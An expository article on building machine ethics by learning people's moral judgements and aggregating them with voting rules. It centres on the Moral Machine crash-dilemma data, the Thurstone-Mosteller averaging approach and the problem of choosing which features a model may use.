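# Building machine ethics from voting and learned human preferences

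## What it means to build machine ethics from people's judgements

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines whose decisions take moral considerations into account. In one approach to building such machines, designers record how a large number of people judge moral cases, train a statistical model to predict those people's judgements in new cases, and combine the predictions with a voting rule. The approach draws on machine learning and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences or judgements combine into a collective decision.

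Machine ethics is distinct from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson explain that ethics for the users of machines makes those users responsible for avoiding misuse, while machine ethics gives the machine itself either ethical principles or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it faces. Voting on learned preferences is one such procedure.

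The motive for machine ethics is practical. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) uses the example of driverless trains in airports and city metros. If an out-of-control train can take a track with five railway workers on it or a track with a child, and its computer has this information, somebody has to decide beforehand whether the computer should use it. For a simple machine in a narrow setting, designers can list every situation and program a response to each, which Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, calls operational morality. When designers can't foresee every situation, the machine needs some capacity to assess its options, which he calls functional morality. Allen, Wallach and Smit set aside the question of whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent, with consciousness or free will, and ask only for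 machines that act as if they were moral agents.

### Top-down and bottom-up design

The literature has long divided designs into top-down and bottom-up. Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe both kinds in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. In a top-down design, the designers start from an already specified ethical theory, work out what it requires computationally, and build algorithms to carry it out. The theory might be utilitarianism (do what produces the most welfare overall), Kant's categorical imperative (act only on principles that everyone could follow) or Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. In a bottom-up design, the designers aim for some standard of good behaviour that they may never put into theoretical terms, and the system reaches it through learning, simulated evolution or something like a child's development. If the designers use a theory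 at all, they use it to describe the task, not to determine the method. Wallach and his co-authors call the distinction helpful but somewhat simplistic, and they expected that designers would eventually need hybrids.

Both families have well-known problems. Asimov wrote story after story about conflicts among his own laws, or between orders from different people. Wallach points out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that utilitarian calculation requires extensive knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of actions, and places a tremendous load on the computer. Bottom-up methods don't require anyone to state a theory, but a learning system still needs a goal, and in his 2007 article Wallach found it unclear what the goal of an evolving moral machine should be or how anyone could usefully define it. Human judgements fill this gap. If people say which of two actions is better in each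 of several thousand cases, a learning algorithm can be fitted to their answers without anyone having to write down a principle.

A machine that learns this way is therefore mostly bottom-up, though somebody must still decide in advance which facts about a case it may use and which voting rule it applies.

### Why researchers turned to people's judgements

Allen and colleagues observed that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior" and people disagree considerably about moral matters. Wallach asked whose morality, or what morality, a designer should implement, and noted that some three thousand years of moral philosophy had not produced a single theory that would satisfy everyone. Autonomous systems were arriving anyway, and a machine in a dilemma cannot wait for philosophers to agree, because staying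 on its present course is also a choice that harms someone.

Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, considered the three main schools of Western ethics as candidate designs. Rules of duty are easy to implement but may be rigid. Calculating consequences is complex and may go wrong. Virtue, in the sense of a trained disposition to act well, is opaque and requires long training towards a criterion that nobody knows. They also saw a problem common to all three. A rule such as "don't lie" doesn't specify machine movements, so a machine must first recognise which acts of communication would be lies in a given context, and that seems to require something close to general intelligence. More detailed rules help only so far, because a strict rule will sometimes produce an outcome that everyone finds unacceptable and sometimes fail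 to cover circumstances that its writers did not foresee. Aristotle's remedy was a judge with the virtue of equity, who corrects or supplements the law in such cases. Greene and colleagues left open how to build that into a machine.

Greene and his co-authors studied mixed groups of people and machines that have to reach common decisions. Voting theory describes how to combine the preferences of several parties, so they asked whether an ethical principle could be represented as the preferences of one more participant, a "dummy" agent, or whether it needs different treatment. Suppose that nine people and one dummy agent, which stands for the principle of keeping promises, vote on a plan that would break a promise. Six people who like the plan can outvote the dummy agent. If the designers instead make the principle a hard constraint, it rules out the plan before the vote, even if all nine people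 support the plan and breaking the promise would save a life. Greene and his co-authors warned that aggregating preferences alone may lead to outcomes that follow no ethical principle at all. They proposed instead a "fusion" of preferences, values and principles, with hard constraints for the most basic laws and softer, ranked constraints for the rest.

They also sketched an approach based on brain research. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, most people feel drawn both to the rule against killing and to saving more lives, and some higher-order process determines which response to trust. A group of artificial agents might work the same way. Some would apply simple rules, others would make limited cost-benefit estimates, and the system would learn how much weight to give each.

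A year later, in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) asked whether every AI application with a moral side needs its own ad hoc rules, or whether a general method is possible. They examined two general methods. One extends game theory, which studies decisions among parties with different interests. They used the example of the trust game, in which player 1 receives $100 and may hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples what she hands back and gives it to player 2, who may then return some to her. If both players care only about money, player 2 will keep everything, so player 1 gives nothing because she foresees this. Real people do give, in both roles, probably because many of them think it wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them. That judgement depends on what player 1 did earlier as well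 as on the final sums, so a moral version of game theory cannot simply add some concern for others to the payoffs and solve the game as usual. A standard game tree also represents letting a runaway train kill one person in the same way as diverting it so that it kills another, although many people see a large moral difference. Conitzer and his co-authors suggested marking one option at each decision point as the passive one.

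Later systems used their other method, in which researchers describe moral dilemmas by a list of morally relevant properties, ask people which action is right, and train a model on the answers. They thought this method could work even when people disagree, because a moral AI need not dictate one true answer. The designers could adopt the values of a particular person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or let the models of many people's values vote on the options. They thought the result might even be morally better than any single person, because individual mistakes would cancel out when the judgements were combined. That claim needs separate examination.

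Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, credit both papers and make the argument more directly. They argue that the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is the lack of a formal specification of true ethical principles, and that aggregating people's opinions is a way to proceed without one. They also ask how a society can agree on ethics when ethicists cannot. A vote does not require agreement, only that people state their preferences and that some procedure turn those conflicting preferences into a decision. This leaves open whether the losers have reason to accept the decision.

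### The process in outline

Suppose a rescue drone can deliver a life raft to only one of several groups of stranded people. The designers first choose how to describe each group, perhaps by the number of people, the chance that the raft arrives in time, and whether children are present. Each recorded property is a feature, and each option the drone might choose is an alternative.

Next the designers collect judgements by showing a volunteer two groups at a time and asking which one the drone should help. Each answer is a pairwise comparison. A few dozen per person may be enough, but they cover a tiny fraction of the situations the drone could meet, and the volunteers will not be available to judge new ones as they arise. So the designers fit a preference model, a statistical model that uses a person's past comparisons to predict what that person would choose in a new case. A simple preference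 model gives each feature a weight. If a volunteer keeps choosing the larger group except when the smaller one includes children, that volunteer's model will give a high weight to group size and a higher one to the presence of children.

In an emergency, the software uses each voter's model to rank the groups in danger, applies a voting rule to the rankings, and sends the drone to the winning group. Noothigattu and colleagues built a similar system for car crashes, using answers from a website called Moral Machine. They merge the individual models into one summary model beforehand, so that the car does not have to run every voter's model in the moments before a collision.

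### Profiles and voting rules

The last step rests on a few terms from social choice theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, pioneered the field in the 18th century. A profile is the collection of all voters' rankings of the alternatives. A voting rule takes a profile and returns one or more winning alternatives, more than one when there is a tie. Here is a profile for 19 voters and three groups of stranded people, A, B and C:

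| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 6 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 4 | C | B | A |

Plurality, the most familiar rule, counts first places only. A has seven of them, B and C have six each, and A wins.

The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points from all voters. With three alternatives, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place zero. A gets 16 points, B gets 20 and C wins with 21.

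A majority comparison determines which of two alternatives more voters rank higher, ignoring the rest. B beats A by 10 to 9 and C by 10 to 9, while C beats A by 12 to 7. Copeland's rule gives each alternative one point for every rival it beats and half a point for every tie. B scores two points, C one and A zero, so B wins.

The same 19 people with the same opinions thus send the raft to three different places under three respectable rules. Plurality looks the worst here, since its winner loses head-to-head to both other options and comes last for ten voters. Choosing between B and C is harder. A majority prefers B to each rival, which seems a strong claim to win, but C comes last for only four voters against B's five, and the Borda count rewards that broader support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute over such cases back to Borda and Condorcet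 themselves and presents good arguments for each side. A designer who picks a voting rule for a moral machine has to take a position in this dispute, which opinion data alone will not settle.

### When majorities go in a circle

Majority comparisons can also fail to produce any winner. Take three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks A over B over C.
- Voter 2 ranks B over C over A.
- Voter 3 ranks C over A over B.

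Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by 2 to 1. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by 2 to 1. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but combining the three by majority vote produces a cycle in which every alternative loses to another.

The other rules do not help, because each alternative has one first place, three Borda points and one Copeland point, so all three rules return a three-way tie. The machine could instead compare two alternatives and match the winner against the third, but then whichever alternative enters last wins. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The programmer's choice of order, which has no moral content, would decide who gets the raft.

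### Two questions to carry forward

Does the process capture what people value? And if it does, would that make its decisions ethical?

Conitzer and colleagues note that people's answers to a dilemma can change with its wording, or with the order in which they meet several dilemmas, so there is reason for caution even before a model is involved. Designers have to decide whether the model should predict human judgements, in which case it should reproduce these shifts, or judge coherently, in which case it should avoid them. If they want coherence, they need a reason to treat one wording as the better guide to what people really think.

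The second question would remain even if the predictions were perfect. David Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is", and some moral philosophers, as Wallach reports in his essay on moral machines, take him to mean that how people decide cannot determine what is right. *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* (2025) lists addressing this gap as an advantage of explicit principles, since a designer can defend a decision by citing the reasons behind the principle. A tally of preferences shows only that many people would have made the same choice, without giving such reasons. Allen and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they considered a moral counterpart to the Turing test. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, and the machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. A machine that copied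 human conduct exactly would pass, and they suspected that this might be too low a standard.

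## A complete system: voting on crash dilemmas

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it can no longer avoid killing someone. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several universities launched it in June 2016 to study how people judge such accidents. Noothigattu and colleagues used the same answers to build a system that makes these decisions. It was the first full implementation of the approach.

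### The website and its dilemmas

In the website's main mode, a visitor sees two pictures of an accident. A car's brakes have failed, and it can stay on course or swerve. Either way, one group of one to five characters dies and another group survives, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they find preferable. The groups come from a cast of 20 characters, including a girl, a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

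A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Two contrast male and female characters, two contrast young and elderly ones, and fitness, social status, species and group size get two each. The remaining dilemma is entirely random. In each dilemma, the software also varies which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors and the different characters allow about 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice.

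*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, it calculated how much changing that factor alone altered a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else that varied. Young characters, for example, were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Babies had the highest chance of survival of any character, and criminals had a lower chance than dogs.

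Awad and colleagues compared these results with the rules that a German government commission on automated driving proposed in 2017, the only official guidelines at that time. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, and the visitors agreed. The visitors also strongly supported sacrificing a few people to save many, which Rule 9 leaves open. But Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which contradicts one of the visitors' strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues advised policymakers who give children no special status to explain why, and to expect a backlash when an autonomous car first sacrifices children, but they did not conclude that the rule was wrong. A machine that votes on these answers will tend to break Rule 9 unless its designers stop it from distinguishing children from adults.

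### Differences between countries

Nearly half a million visitors also completed a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These characteristics made little difference to their choices, and none reversed a preference. For instance, both men and women tended to spare women, but women did so more strongly.

Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

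The preferences for sparing young people and for sparing people of high status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also show a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. Only two preferences are similar in strength across all three clusters: a weak one for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for sparing people who cross legally.

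Some of these differences correlate with culture and institutions. Visitors from individualistic cultures favored the larger group more strongly, and visitors from collectivistic cultures favored the young less strongly. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality treated high- and low-status characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues took the correlations as a sign that the game measures something real, though they did not try to establish causes.

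This variation is a problem for any system that averages the whole dataset. A single worldwide weight for youth is likely to be too high for the typical Eastern respondent and too low for the typical Southern one. The average will also lean towards the countries with the most respondents, and the number per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

Visitors chose whether to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer. The dilemmas also assume that the car knows for certain who everybody is and who will die, and critics dispute whether choices under such conditions reveal people's values. Researchers still use the results as a reference point. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 generated dilemmas to measure how much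 language models' preferences on the nine factors differ from those of the original visitors.

### From answers to weights

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 people. Their system describes each alternative by 23 features: whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 types, and how many there are in total. The website also varied whether the car swerves, but the features leave this out, so the system cannot represent a preference for staying on course. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious whether a car should consider gender or profession.

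The next step is to fit a preference model to each person's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which each alternative has a value plus normally distributed noise, and the person chooses the alternative with the higher total. They also assumed that an alternative's value is linear in its features. The value is β · x, the sum of the features in x after each is multiplied by its weight in β.

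The noise represents the fact that people do not always answer similar questions in the same way. In this model, the noise on each alternative has a variance of 1/2. A comparison between alternatives x and z involves two independent noise terms, so their difference has a variance of 1. The probability that the person chooses x over z is therefore

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If both alternatives have the same value, the result is Φ(0), or 0.5. If x is better by one unit, the person chooses it with probability Φ(1), about 0.84.

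The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. Suppose that in the first comparison the person chose x₁ and rejected z₁, in the second chose x₂ and rejected z₂, and so on. The probability of all the answers together is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is

L(β) = log Φ(β · (x₁ − z₁)) + log Φ(β · (x₂ − z₂)) + …

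This function is concave, so it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. A computer can maximise it quickly, which matters when there are 1.3 million people to fit.

### One set of weights for everyone

Noothigattu and colleagues gave the summary model, which the car uses in place of the 1.3 million individual ones, the same Thurstone-Mosteller form. Ideally, the summary would reproduce the mean of all the voters' profiles for any set of alternatives, but there is no simple formula for the weights that come closest. They matched utilities instead, meaning each alternative's value plus noise, and proved that the best match under a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions is the plain average of all the weight vectors:

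β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

When the car faces a dilemma, its software calculates β̄ · x for each available outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intended this only as a last resort, when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not determine what it should do. They hoped designers would add ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only where those principles gave no answer.

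Researchers who combine individual models directly still average them by default, according to *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026). They do so even though *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) found that averaging can give a minority less than its proportional share of disputed decisions.

### Why the common voting rules agree

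Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters for their summary model. A designer would expect it to matter, because in the earlier life raft example plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule chose three different winners from the same 19 rankings.

Because the model includes noise, it assigns a probability to every possible ranking of the available outcomes. They treat each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking, which turns the model into a profile. Their theorem covers every voting rule that has three properties:

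- Anonymity: only the share of voters with each ranking matters, and not who those voters are.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike, so if two alternatives trade places in every ranking, they also trade results.
- Monotonicity: if a winning alternative moves up in some rankings, it still wins, and no losing alternative becomes a winner.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland all have these properties. The theorem is that under any such rule, the alternative with the highest score wins or ties for first place.

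The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates alternative b if every ranking that places a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an alternative with a higher score swap-dominates one with a lower score. If a's score μₐ is at least as high as b's score μ_b, then for any two utility levels u₁ > u₂, a is at least as likely to have utility u₁ and b utility u₂ as the other way round. Comparing the normal densities for the two cases reduces this claim to (u₁ − u₂)(μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0, which is true because neither factor is negative. Adding up over all the utilities that produce a given ranking extends the result from utilities to rankings.

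Suppose that a swap-dominates b, but some rule with the three properties selects b and rejects a. Some rankings with a above b will have more supporters than their exchanged versions. For these extra supporters, move b up until it is just below a. By monotonicity, b still wins and a still loses. Then move a down to b's old place, and a must still lose. But the profile is now the original with a and b exchanged throughout, so by neutrality a should win, which is a contradiction.

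The alternative with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, so if it lost, all the others would lose too. A voting rule has to return at least one winner, so the highest-scoring alternative must be one of the winners.

The model also avoids another problem with voting rules, which is that removing some outcomes can change the choice between those that remain. Suppose that half the voters rank five outcomes in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. For each pair of voters, one from each half, the Borda count gives x six points and y five, so x wins. If u and v then turn out to be impossible, y beats x by three points to two, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. A car using such a rule might change its choice between two outcomes because a third was blocked. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with Borda or Copeland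 when the profile comes from their model.

However, the theorem does not resolve the old dispute between voting rules. Among the 19 voters in the life-raft example, four ranked A over B over C and none ranked B over A over C, so B does not swap-dominate A. Six ranked B over C over A and only three ranked A over C over B, so A does not swap-dominate B either. No single Thurstone-Mosteller model can produce this profile. The averaging step avoids the dispute by replacing the voters' own rankings with a profile on which the rules agree. This treats differences between people as random variation around one shared set of weights.

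### When the average overrules the voters

Averaging can change a decision. Suppose there are only two features, the number of people saved and whether they are crossing lawfully (1 if they are, 0 if not). The car can save two people crossing unlawfully, (2, 0), or one person crossing lawfully, (1, 1).

| | Weight per person saved | Weight for lawful crossing | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (1, 1) | Probability of choosing (2, 0) |
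|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.788 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.655 |
| Voter 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.097 |
| Averaged weights | 0.667 | 0.700 | 1.333 | 1.367 | 0.487 |

Two of the three voters favour saving the two people. The mean of their probabilities is 0.513, so a Borda count on their combined profile also favours saving two, by a narrow margin. But the averaged weights give the lawful pedestrian the higher score, so the car saves one person instead of two. The theorem still holds, because every rule it covers would produce this result on the summary model's profile, which differs from the profile of the three voters.

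Voter 3 wins because of the size of her weights. In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, the noise is the same for everyone, so people with larger weights choose more consistently. If both of voter 3's weights were a quarter smaller, her more likely choice in every comparison would stay the same, but the averaged weights would favour saving two people. Consistent voters therefore have more influence on the average than hesitant ones. Their consistency might reflect strong conviction or a crude rule, such as always saving whoever is crossing lawfully.

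Noothigattu and colleagues suggested that a mixture of several models might summarise the voters more accurately than a single model. But their theorem would not apply to a mixture, and the designer would again have to choose a voting rule.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. They generated noisy comparisons for 20 voters with 10 features, fitted a model to each voter, and then checked whether a Borda count chose the same winner with the fitted models as with the true ones. Each test case had five alternatives. They also repeated the test with one setting changed at a time:

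| Setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

More voters helped, probably because individual errors partly cancel, but more features hurt. A separate test of the averaging step used the true weights. The summary model's winner matched that of the full set of voters in up to 93.9% of cases as the number of voters grew.

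Nobody knows the true weights behind the real data, so the researchers could test only the averaging. They generated 3,000 test cases and estimated the Borda winner across all 1.3 million fitted models by sampling voters at random and drawing a ranking from each one's model. The summary model chose the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two alternatives and 95.1% with ten.

These two figures measure only how little the decisions change when an average replaces the separate models, so they could be just as high if every model predicted its voter's choices poorly. Noothigattu and colleagues did not compare the system's choices with new human votes, and even perfect agreement with such votes would not show that the choices were morally right.

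Agreement may be high partly because the voters are fairly alike. Baharav and colleagues compared five ways of combining preferences on three datasets, including the Moral Machine, and found that people's weights were similar enough for all five to perform well. The methods diverged only when the researchers selected parts of the data with more disagreement.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) is a better guide to how well such models predict people. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths took about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which only pedestrians were at risk, trained models on 80% of them and tested on the rest. A linear model with one set of weights for everyone, including penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, predicted 75.6% of the choices. A neural network predicted 76.8%. No model of this kind could do much better, because people disagree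 about the same dilemma. Even a table of how people actually answered each dilemma would match only 80.4% of individual choices.

The linear model comes close to that ceiling, but it makes serious mistakes on some types of dilemma. In some, a car could either stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of these, about 30% of visitors chose to kill the person, while the linear model predicted about 70%, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the extra value of a human. The model needed a separate rule that people come before animals. Agrawal and colleagues also found that visitors were more forgiving of illegal crossing when everyone in the group was a child than when an adult was present. A linear model cannot capture this, because adding the same adult to both sides leaves the difference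 in value unchanged.

Some of the answers are suspect. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the result to noise, but sampling error could hardly produce such a large gap, and repeated or automated answers seem more likely. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise from careless visitors to cancel out when they averaged the models, which is reasonable if the mistakes are independent but not if they are all in the same direction.

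### Fourteen answers per person

The weakest part of the system is the amount of data for each voter. The average visitor made about 14 comparisons, roughly one session, but each model has 23 weights. Someone who never saw a homeless character gave no direct evidence about the weight on homelessness. In general, when there are fewer independent comparisons than weights, many sets of weights fit all the answers perfectly. Scaling up any of these sets raises the likelihood further, so it has no maximum unless the analyst adds a constraint, such as a penalty on large weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that 14 comparisons might not be enough for accurate models of individual voters. In their simulations with 20 features, 30 comparisons per voter gave only 74.6% accuracy, although with just 20 voters, errors had less opportunity to cancel.

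Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, proposed a remedy that uses other people's answers. They assumed that the members of a group, such as the residents of a country, have weights that vary around a shared group norm. Their hierarchical model estimates the norm, how much people vary around it and each person's own weights together. If a person has answered only a few questions, the model uses the group norm to estimate what those answers don't reveal. The model also learns which weights tend to go together. In a group where people who care strongly about babies also care strongly about pregnant women, a person's answer about babies is also evidence of how much they care about pregnant women.

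Kim and colleagues used a slightly different formula for the choices, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one alternative is a logistic function of the difference in value. They also replaced the characters with abstract features, such as being old, female or a doctor. To test the method, they fitted it to each person's first eight answers and predicted the next five. The hierarchical model outperformed the simpler alternatives and became steadily more accurate as they increased the number of people from 4 to 128, whereas adding people did not improve predictions when they modelled each person in isolation. The hierarchical model also predicted which dilemmas people would find difficult, since American visitors took longer to answer when its predicted probabilities for the two choices were closer.

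The method can misrepresent people with unusual views. If someone differs sharply from her group but has answered only a few questions, the model will overestimate how typical she is, and the vote cast on her behalf will partly repeat the group's opinion. More answers from her would reduce this effect.

More recent studies avoid the problem by changing who counts as a voter. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens out bots and uses only people who gave between 100 and 500 answers. This leaves enough data for each person but limits the sample to visitors willing to judge at least 100 fatal accidents. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as the voters, each with its own set of 24 weights and at least 1,000 completed scenarios. Each country has far more than 14 answers, but disagreements within it are lost before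 the voting starts.

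## Choosing what the machine may take into account

Before anyone votes, designers choose which properties of a case a model may take into account. This choice, called feature selection, is a moral decision as well as a technical one. It determines what the voters' answers can be about. Designers can still change whose answers the machine counts, by screening the voters or treating countries as voters, but this doesn't change what those answers can be about.

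In a linear model, leaving out a feature has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero for every voter. If two outcomes differ only in a property that the model omits, every voter's model gives them the same score, and no voting rule can separate them, however many people vote. Designers of rule-based systems face a similar choice when they decide which predicates their rules may use.

### Describing a dilemma by its moral features

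Conitzer and colleagues thought in 2017 that computers could not yet work from a verbal description of a dilemma, so someone would have to translate each case into a list of feature values. Part of this list is easy to write in a narrow domain. For a car about to crash, they suggested the expected number of deaths under each action and who was at fault. For a donated kidney, they suggested the chance that a patient's body rejects it and how urgently the patient needs it. They found hard cases even in these domains, such as when one of two possible recipients has made a large donation to medical research. Some people will think the donation should count and others will find the idea offensive, but a designer has to decide whether to include it in the list.

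They mainly wanted to find a set of abstract features that apply across domains, so that they would not have to repeat this exercise for every new machine. They looked for candidates in psychology and philosophy. The psychologists Haidt and Joseph had proposed five foundations of moral judgement: harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty, authority, and purity. The philosopher Bernard Gert had compiled a very inclusive list of morally relevant features. Some candidates concern the past, as in the trust game. Breaking a promise, or harming someone who once helped you, can seem wrong for reasons other than who lives and who dies.

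Abstract features such as disloyalty are harder to measure than concrete ones such as the number of pedestrians, which a camera can count. Someone has to judge whether an act is disloyal or unfair before a model can use that feature, and this is itself a moral judgement. Concrete features avoid the problem, but designers have to choose them again for each domain.

### Including, omitting and blurring

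Noothigattu and colleagues list the choice of features as a limitation of their crash system, and they agree with Conitzer and colleagues that it is likely to be a major issue for any approach based on machine learning. They think later versions could fix at least some of the system's limitations. A later version could have a better list of features, but someone would still have to write it.

Besides the contentious use of gender and profession, they mention that their alternatives are too coarse and omit probabilities and degrees of harm. A feature list can go wrong in three ways.

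The features a machine considers can include some that should not count. The Moral Machine's character types record gender and profession, so the model can learn the visitors' preference for sparing women and executives, and the car will act on it.

A model can omit something that should count, such as probability. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 10% chance of killing two people and another is certain to kill one. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second. A model that records only how many people are in danger would choose the second, because it endangers fewer people.

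The chosen features can also be too coarse. A single category for elderly people covers both a 66-year-old and a 95-year-old, and a system that records people only as dead or unharmed cannot record a broken leg. The model learns one weight for the whole category. That weight reflects the typical case people had in mind, but the model also applies it to cases that are far from typical.

Correcting one fault can make another worse. A more detailed list of features leaves out less and draws finer distinctions, but it also gives people's prejudices more ways to affect their answers. Each additional feature also requires more answers from every voter.

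### The German rule

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) dealt with improper features by banning them. Its Rule 9, which conflicts with the visitors' preference for sparing the young, prohibits distinctions based on personal features. iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, and the law firm Hunton both list the features named in the rule as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The list does not mention profession or homelessness, but the general ban seems to cover them.

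Applying the rule strictly to the crash system would merge the 18 human character types into a single count of people. The software would still record how many humans, dogs and cats were in danger, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally, since legality concerns what people do rather than who they are. The commission's chair said that the guidelines take account of human dignity, among other things, and dignity is a reason that does not depend on what most people prefer. But the rule only tells designers what to leave out, not what else to record.

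### When the model learns the wrong thing

Leaving out a feature can distort the weights the model learns for the others. Suppose a hospital wants software to allocate its last ventilator and asks volunteers to judge pairs of patients. The volunteers care only about how many years of life each patient is expected to gain from treatment, and they value each year at 0.1. But the designers record only whether a patient is young or old. Young patients gain 20 more years on average, and 20 × 0.1 = 2.0, so the model learns a bonus of 2.0 for youth, even though no volunteer cares about youth itself.

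Then two unusual patients arrive. The older one would gain 15 years and the younger one, who has other serious illnesses, would gain 5. By the volunteers' own standard, the older patient is ahead by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, a volunteer who knew the facts would choose the older patient with a probability of Φ(1.0), about 0.84. The fitted model uses only whether each patient is young or old, so it puts the younger patient ahead by 2.0 and predicts a probability of Φ(2.0), about 0.98, that the volunteer would choose the younger one. Every volunteer's model does the same, so the vote unanimously favours the patient whom all the volunteers would rank second.

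Testing the model's accuracy would hardly reveal the fault. Suppose the gap in life-years between the young and old patients in each pair is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. This unrecorded variation acts as extra noise, so the fitted bonus shrinks from 2.0 to 2.0/√2, about 1.41, but the model still predicts 92.1% of the volunteers' choices. Recording life-years would raise this figure by less than one percentage point. Yet in 2.3% of pairs the age-only model picks the patient who would gain fewer life-years, and in all of these the patient passed over is an older person with unusually good prospects.

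### Asking people which features matter

Designers could ask the public what should be on the list. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, did this for the allocation of ventilators to COVID-19 patients. Conitzer was a member of the team. In June 2020 they asked 525 UK residents to name, in their own words, five features that doctors should consider and five that it would be wrong to consider, and to explain each choice. These were the most frequent answers:

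| Should count | Share of participants | Should not count | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 81% | Race | 56% |
| General health | 73% | Gender | 45% |
| Prospect of recovery | 72% | Economic status | 41% |
| Dependents | 36% | Religion | 24% |
| COVID symptoms | 31% | Social status | 24% |
| Patient's wishes | 12% | Age | 19% |

At the end of that year, 505 other residents rated 30 features from −3 (should count strongly against a patient) to +3 (should count strongly in the patient's favour).

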